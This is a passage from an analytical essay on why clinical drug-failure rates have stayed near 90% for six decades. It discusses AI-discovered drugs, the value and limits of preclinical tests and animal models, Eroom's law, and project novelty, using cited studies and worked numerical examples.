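The evidence for this is still limited. IQVIA counted only programs in which it could verify that AI was used, and Roland calls the group "relatively small" without giving its size. Most of the programs used AI to design a molecule for an already known target, and such targets may be less risky whether or not AI designs the drug. Companies built around AI may also differ from other small companies in their funding, staff or choice of diseases.

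Other counts show a similar pattern. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80–90% succeeded in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives almost the same figures from the data company PitchBook and compares the 40% with an industry average of 29%. But PitchBook found only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. Even if all ten had been Phase II trials, ten ordinary drugs would match or beat 40% about a third of the time. The counts may also include many of the same drugs.

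Results for individual drugs are mixed. Rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for a lung-scarring disease, had positive mid-stage results in 2025. In the same year, Recursion dropped its leading AI-discovered drug after early signs of benefit faded. Santoro argues that AI has learned to design molecules because chemistry has firm rules and plenty of data, while choosing a target depends on disease biology that scientists only partly understand. The clearest gains so far are in Phase I, which is consistent with this argument.

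### What better tests cost and what they miss

Better tests may be expensive. In the example with 10,000 candidates, the better test saves $63 billion in trials, or $6.3 million per candidate screened. The company should switch only if the extra cost per candidate, including the cost of developing the test, is less than that. Where no available test predicts well, Scannell and colleagues recommend spending as little as possible on testing. Regulators ask for little evidence from such tests before the first trials of a cancer drug, but some companies still pay for animal studies that predict poorly.

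A stricter test may also reject drugs that work. Prontosil had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form, so a company that screened drugs only that way would have rejected it. Requiring genetic support can also rule out the targets of effective drugs. Minikel and colleagues looked at 12 targets of approved drugs for type 2 diabetes and found genetic support for only 7, even after two very large recent studies.

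In the first example, if each drug is worth $2,000 million, the better test is worth using only if it passes more than 47 of the 100 good candidates. If it passed only 40, the failure rate would still fall from 92.5% to 83%, but the company would be worse off.

Companies can also improve their success rate by moving to diseases where good tests already exist, but this does little for patients with other diseases. Genetic evidence is most useful for drugs that change the course of a disease. It may be less useful for drugs that relieve symptoms such as pain. Those drugs often act on the same few targets in many diseases. If every company follows the same evidence, they may all pursue the same projects. Deep Phenotype cites a 2025 analysis by L.E.K. Consulting in which about a quarter of roughly 13,600 drug–target pairings involved just 37 targets.

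Companies don't seem to have crowded much into genetically supported targets yet. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the target-disease pairs in active trials and 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A good bet with a poor test

A company can be right to run trials that a better test would have prevented. In the first example, a candidate that passes the poorer test has a 7.5% chance of success, well above the 4% needed to break even. Each trial is worth about $70 million on average after costs, so the company should run all 1,070, for an expected net value of $74 billion. With the better test, it would run 278 trials, about three-quarters fewer, and its expected net value would be $138 billion.

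This criticism applies to a company only if it could have obtained the better test at a reasonable cost. The planners of the tirilazad trials already had what they needed for such a test, but hepatitis C researchers had to wait about ten years for replicons.

Some worthwhile tests may never be developed, because most of the benefit would go to companies other than the one that paid. Suppose a new toxicity test would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $100 million. The total saving would be $1 billion, but no company would pay $300 million to save $100 million. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $30 million and gain $70 million overall. But a company that used the test for free while the other nine paid would gain the full $100 million.

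Scannell and colleagues argue that drug research does work this way. A company can patent a new molecule and stop others from selling it. Knowledge about which tests and targets work is harder to protect, because rivals can learn it from published trials or by hiring the company's scientists. Gilead earned so much from its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi that American politicians investigated the price, while few people outside the field have heard of the replicon tests that made such drugs possible. Mellnik and Scannell add that investors who use the standard valuation method have no practical way to value a better test, so they tend to fund new molecules.

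Some companies will still build a test for themselves if it saves them enough money or they can keep it secret for a few years. For the rest, Scannell and colleagues suggest that companies working on the same disease should pay for tests jointly. Existing partnerships have mostly produced shared data, research materials and standards. Universities could do more of the work, but they aren't usually set up for the long and often dull job of checking a test against drugs with known results. That job also requires results from drugs that failed in people, and companies have never published many of those results.

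## What six decades of steady failure can show

The clinical failure rate was about 90% in the 1960s and 91% in the 2010s. This record proves that the tests used to screen drugs before trials never improved only if nothing else changed that would have pushed the rate up. Many people do read it as proof, because better tests should keep bad candidates out of trials. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) calls the record the "staggering" consequence of a system that concentrates on safety before human trials and leaves the question of benefit until later.

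At least four explanations fit a steady rate. Each also predicts something that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What else we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Tests before trials stayed poor | Candidates for the same kind of target fail as often as they used to, except where a much better test has arrived |
| Easy targets ran out while the science improved | Success rates rise for familiar kinds of target, while companies move on to harder ones |
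| Regulators and older drugs raised the bar | Trials become larger and more expensive, and failures rise most where patients already have good, cheap drugs |
| Companies take more risk when their tools improve | Novel projects become more common, and each success is worth more or each attempt costs less |

More than one explanation may be true, and the mixture may have changed over time. According to the trade magazine Drug Target Review, Scannell thinks that some early laboratory and animal tests predicted results in people surprisingly well, particularly for infections, high blood pressure and excess stomach acid. Between the 1950s and 1970s, researchers could also move quickly into human trials, sometimes after very little laboratory work. Cheap trials may therefore explain much of the 90% failure rate of the 1960s, but they can't explain the 91% rate of the 2010s.

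### Groenen's letter and the reply

Filipova and colleagues linked the steady failure rate to animal testing partly by discounting stricter rules as the main cause. They accepted that these rules may have caused more failures, but thought they had mainly removed marginal drugs. They concluded that high failure rates were "more likely attributable to the poor translatability of current preclinical evaluations", which rely heavily on animals. They added that research on cancer, the brain and the heart uses many animals and has some of the highest failure rates. That pattern is weak evidence, since researchers may use more animals in those fields because the diseases are hard to understand.

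A workshop report from the Academy of Medical Sciences (2026) similarly attributes the roughly 90% failure rate "in large part" to models that don't reflect the complexity of real patients. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018) went further in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, arguing that most animal models are "bound to fail". Ritskes-Hoitinga later worked on the six-decade study.

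In his letter, Groenen objected that the study confused where a drug fails with why it fails. He thought animal testing alone explained the record less well than the whole chain of decisions, which includes the choice of target and disease, the measurements researchers use to select patients, and the design of the trial. He also doubted that tests on human cells would solve the problem, because researchers who use them still don't know which target matters in the disease.

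Filipova and colleagues replied that they had never called animal models the root cause of failure. They had used the phrase "primary driver" once, about biological factors in general. That is accurate, but their sentence about poor translatability went further than their data, which cover only failure rates and the reasons companies reported. They also replied that tests on human cells can help identify the right target because they avoid differences between species.

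Groenen's "economic equilibrium" is compatible with their reply that most reported failures were biological. A company that can afford more failures will test more doubtful ideas about disease, and most of the resulting drugs will fail because the ideas are wrong. Its records will list lack of benefit as the reason, even though the company tested so many doubtful drugs for economic reasons.

A different weakness of Groenen's explanation is that an equilibrium wouldn't necessarily keep the failure rate steady. In the earlier example with 1,130 projects, raising the cost of an attempt from $80 million to $120 million lowered the best failure rate from 91% to 77%. With the same projects to choose from, the rate stays steady only if the value of a success rises about as fast as the cost of an attempt. According to the reply, the sources Groenen cites describe falling research efficiency but don't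 measure how much economic forces contribute to failure.

The two sides also disagree about the 1990s, when companies learned to screen out drugs that the body absorbs badly or clears too quickly. Groenen argues that this changed why drugs failed without reducing failures. Filipova and colleagues answer that the researchers who reported the change suggested this only as a possibility.

Even solving that problem completely would have had a fairly small effect. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates fail, 36 of them because the body handles the drug badly. If chemists fixed those 36, the drugs would still have to be safe and effective. The other 64 candidates produced 10 approvals, and at that rate the 36 would produce about 6 more, so the failure rate would fall from 90% to about 84%. In the six-decade record, the failure rate rose slightly between the 1990s and the 2000s. Other problems may have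 grown, companies may have used their better chemistry on harder projects, or the average for the 1990s may be wrong.

### What "lack of efficacy" leaves open

Suppose a drug that blocks a protein helps mice with heart failure live longer, but patients who take it do no better than those on a placebo. Mice may have been a poor model because the protein matters in them but not in people. Or the protein may matter only early in the disease, and the trial enrolled patients whose hearts were already badly damaged. The dose may have been too low, or the trial too small to detect a modest benefit. The company would report a lack of efficacy in every case.

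Small trials alone can produce a noticeable share of these failures. Suppose that 30 of 100 drugs work, the trials detect a real benefit 80% of the time, and no useless drug passes. Then 76 drugs will fail for lack of efficacy, and 6 of them (8%) will be drugs that work. If smaller trials detect a real benefit only half the time, 85 will fail, and 15 of them (18%) will be drugs that work.

Reviews of particular fields also have difficulty separating the causes of failure. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, which covers treatments for sudden injuries tested in small rodents, found that the early evidence was consistently too optimistic, but it could not fully separate the effects of poor animal models from those of badly chosen patients, doses and trial sizes. *The Translational Value of Preclinical Research*, a review of research on the retina, adds that too little of a drug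 may reach the tissue, and that business considerations can stop a program whose biology is still plausible.

The animal tests are also only part of the selection process. EARA reports on an industry survey of 45 drug companies, in which 73% used non-animal methods to check targets and 58% used them to judge whether a candidate might work. The survey doesn't show how much weight companies gave to each method, or how they chose drugs in the 1960s.

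*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Macleod and colleagues, 2024), a review of 367 treatments, gives a more mixed picture of animal studies. Of the treatments tested in animals, 50% reached a human study, 40% reached a randomized trial and 5% won approval, but positive results in animals and in people agreed 86% of the time. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, quoted by EARA, pointed to the large drop between the bigger human trials and approval, which may have little to do with the animal models.

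The 86% may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results and small human trials produce many false positives. The 5% may be too low, because approval took a median of ten years from the animal studies. Some treatments had not had enough time, and perhaps nobody tried to license others.

In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) agrees that treatments can miss approval for reasons unrelated to animals, such as lack of money or manufacturing problems. But he argues that when a drug helps animals and then fails to help people, the animals were by definition a poor guide. He adds that the apparent benefits of treatments shrink when researchers make animal studies more rigorous.

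Sueur takes this shrinkage as evidence against animal research, but it could also be a reason to do the research more carefully. If sloppy studies exaggerate the benefits of useless drugs, rigorous ones would find smaller benefits, and companies could reject more of these drugs before clinical trials. But the average size of the benefit doesn't show whether rigorous studies are better at ranking drugs that work in people above those that don't, which they would need to be to predict human results better.

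### The missing drugs

Nobody can judge a test properly from only the drugs that passed it. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 candidates, and its animal tests reject 900. Of the 100 that enter trials, 10 succeed and 90 fail. The table shows two possibilities for the 900 rejected drugs.

| | Useful test | Useless test |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected drugs that would have worked | 5 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
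| Share of all good drugs that passed the test | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Share of all bad drugs that passed the test | 90 of 985 (9%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Clinical failure rate | 90% | 90% |

The two tests lead to identical clinical results, even though the useful one is about seven times as likely to pass a good drug as a bad one and the useless one does no better than random selection. The useless test also rejected 90 drugs that patients could have used.

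This gap affects both sides of the argument over animal testing. In *Why do so many promising compounds never become drugs?*, an article from a group that supports animal research, Magee (2019) complains that campaigners use the 90% figure as proof that animal tests fail. He is right that the figure doesn't prove this, but Filipova and colleagues are also right that a long list of rejected drugs doesn't prove that the tests work, because nobody knows how those drugs would have done in people.

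Researchers can at least compare safety results in animals and people for the drugs that entered trials. Filipova and colleagues cite one such comparison by the IQ Consortium, the industry group behind the survey of 45 companies. Of the harms that appeared in people, 48% had first appeared in animals. When animals showed no harm, people showed none 86% of the time, and when animals showed harm, people did too 43% of the time.

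These and the other figures in the analysis imply that harm appeared in people in about 20% of cases. Someone who always predicted "no harm" would have been right 80% of the time, so a clean result in animals added only a little reassurance. A warning in animals roughly doubled the chance of harm, from 20% to 43%, so the tests were informative but far from reliable. The comparison leaves out drugs that looked too dangerous to give to people, and the tests may have been most useful for identifying those.

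### Output per dollar

The industry's research has become far less productive since the 1960s, although the failure rate has barely changed. Scannell says on the podcast Beginner's Mind that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of spending halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010. He and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

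If we ignore the delay between spending and approval, the failure rate and Eroom's law are linked by a simple formula:

new drugs per dollar = likelihood of approval / research spending per candidate entering trials

The number of new drugs per dollar halved every nine years from 1963 to 2010, which amounts to about a 37-fold fall. In the six-decade record, the average likelihood of approval fell only from 10.3% in the 1960s to 9.2% in the 2010s. Spending per candidate must therefore have risen about 33-fold after inflation. The early failure rates are uncertain, but even if the likelihood of approval had been 20% in the 1960s, its fall to 9.2% would explain only about a twofold fall in new drugs per dollar.

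Someone who wants to show that drug research has become less efficient should therefore point to its costs, because the failure rate hardly reflects the decline. The same figures are awkward for the Hacker News reader who thought a steady rate might mean that science had kept pace with harder problems. If it did keep pace, it needed over 30 times as much money per candidate to do so. (Some of that money bought larger trials that can detect rarer side effects, which benefits patients even if it doesn't lead to more drugs.)

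Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes of Eroom's law, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. If everyone could listen to the Beatles for free, and new songs sold only if they were better, songwriters would struggle. Drug companies face a similar problem because old drugs become cheap generics and still work as well as before. Scannell's example is metformin, a cheap and effective diabetes pill that any new diabetes drug has to compete with.

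Another cause is the "cautious regulator" problem. Regulators add requirements after a drug causes harm and rarely remove them later, so trials become larger and slower. The paper also lists the "throw money at it" tendency. Companies add staff and projects to keep up with rivals, without getting more drugs for the money. The extra spending can raise the cost of each drug without changing the failure rate.

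The last proposed cause is too much faith in basic research and brute force. Companies expected studying isolated proteins and screening huge numbers of molecules against them to raise the odds of success in trials. These methods often replaced slower tests in whole animals that had worked well, as happened in the failed search for new antibiotics. Laboratory work became much more efficient by its own measures, but the share of drugs that succeeded in people didn't rise.

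Scannell objects to the simpler explanation many people prefer, that companies pursued the easiest targets first. He says its supporters usually have no measure of how hard the remaining targets are except how fast companies are producing new drugs. If they infer that the remaining targets are harder only from the decline in new drugs, they can't then use the harder targets to explain that decline.

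Output per dollar has probably fallen more slowly since about 2010. In Deloitte's series for the largest companies, the average cost per drug rose about 2.2-fold between 2010 and 2025. At the 1950–2010 pace, it would have risen about 3.2-fold, even after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because Deloitte covers few companies and counts drugs in late development.

### Signs of recovery

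Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, found that research had begun to improve after 2010 in ways that don't depend on spending. They followed 50,150 projects in the United States, Europe and Japan, each pairing one drug with one disease. They counted a project as a failure if it didn't move to the next phase within four years, so the last phases they could assess began in 2013.

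Failure rates were lower for phases that began in 2010–2013 than for those that began in 2000–2009. The improvement was statistically significant in every phase except Phase III, but clinical failure rates were still higher than in the 1990s. Companies also identified hopeless projects sooner. However, Phase I became faster, and faster trials look more successful under a four-year limit, so part of the Phase I improvement may be due to speed.

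Most of the gain came from biotechnology companies. Multiplying the pass rates for Phases I to III gives 1.6% for their projects in 2000–2009 and 3.7% in 2010–2013. For projects at pharmaceutical companies, the result was about 3% in both periods. (These figures are lower than other estimates partly because slow projects count as failures.)

Pammolli and colleagues also measured how novel each project was:

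novelty = 1 / (n + 1) × N / (N + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier projects with the same mechanism (the way the drug acts on the body), and N is the number of all earlier projects. If a drug has several mechanisms, n refers to the least common one. N soon becomes so large that the second fraction is almost 1, so a drug with a new mechanism scores about 1 and one with nine predecessors scores about 0.1. The researchers scored the novelty of diseases in the same way.

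The median novelty of new projects rose for both mechanisms and diseases. Because n can only grow, companies that kept repeating old ideas would have seen their novelty scores fall. The share of projects for rare diseases rose from 3% in 1990 to about 16% in 2017. Companies also shifted their research towards disease areas with high sales and low success rates.

Projects became more novel and companies moved into harder areas, yet the failure rate fell for a few years. This is roughly what we should see if companies take more risk as their tools improve. Rare diseases also fit the "better than the Beatles" explanation. Their patients often have no good older drug for a new one to beat, and failure rates for these projects fell in every phase except Phase III.

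In the same data, successful projects had a median novelty of 0.083, compared with 0.015 for failures. A typical success therefore had about 11 predecessors, and a typical failure about 66. Krieger and colleagues found that novel drugs fail more often, but they measured novelty by chemical structure and compared drugs for the same disease that entered development at the same time. Pammolli and colleagues compared all successes with all failures. Crowded fields such as cancer have low novelty scores and high failure rates, which could produce the difference in medians even if novelty made no individual drug more likely to succeed.

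The results also varied by disease. Cancer drugs did better in the early stages, and drugs for infections did better in Phases II and III. Drugs for the nervous system did worse in Phase III, and no Alzheimer's project passed that phase in either period. Pammolli and colleagues blame this partly on animal models that predict poorly and on a lack of good ways to measure brain diseases in patients. Poor tests may therefore explain much of the failure in brain diseases but less of it in other diseases.

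The recovery is consistent with the rise that Smietana and colleagues found up to 2014. But it may have been brief, because the Biomedtracker success rates are lower for 2014–2023 than for earlier years.

### The same rate with more or less value

An invented example shows how much can change while the failure rate stays steady. An industry runs 100 projects in each of two decades, each costing $80 million. A success is worth $2 billion against an easier target and $6 billion against a harder one.

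| | First decade | Later decade |
|---|---|---|
| Easier targets | 80 projects, 8 successes (10%) | 20 projects, 3 successes (15%) |
| Harder targets | 20 projects, 1 success (5%) | 80 projects, 6 successes (7.5%) |
| Overall failure rate | 91% | 91% |
| Value of successes | $22,000 million | $42,000 million |
| Value minus costs | $14,000 million | $34,000 million |

The chance of success rose by half for both kinds of target, and the net value more than doubled. The overall failure rate stayed at 91% because the industry moved to harder targets. If the two decades had come in the opposite order, the failure rate would also have stayed steady, but the industry would have become worse at both kinds of target and moved to easier ones. If each attempt in the later decade had cost $400 million, the net value would have fallen to $2,000 million despite the better science.

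To find out which of these happened, researchers would have to compare success rates for the same kind of target over time. If those rates had stayed flat for decades, poor tests would be the more likely explanation. If they had risen while projects became more novel, companies would more likely have used better tools to attempt harder projects. Comparing rates within a disease area is a crude substitute, since the cancer drugs of 1990 and 2013 mostly acted on different proteins.

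Researchers would also need to know the cost of each attempt. Chancellor told Pharmaceutical Executive that large companies spend an average of $108 million to add a new drug to the pipeline, and that the least efficient spend four times as much as the most efficient.

Finally, they would need to know how much each approved drug improves patients' health. An industry that replaced a few major treatments with the same number of slight improvements would have the same failure rate but do less good. Health economist Woods (2025) argued in *Nature* that developing fewer new drugs would be better for health worldwide. The studies behind the six-decade record don't list the drugs they counted, so nobody can use them to answer these questions by sorting the successes by target, cost or benefit.
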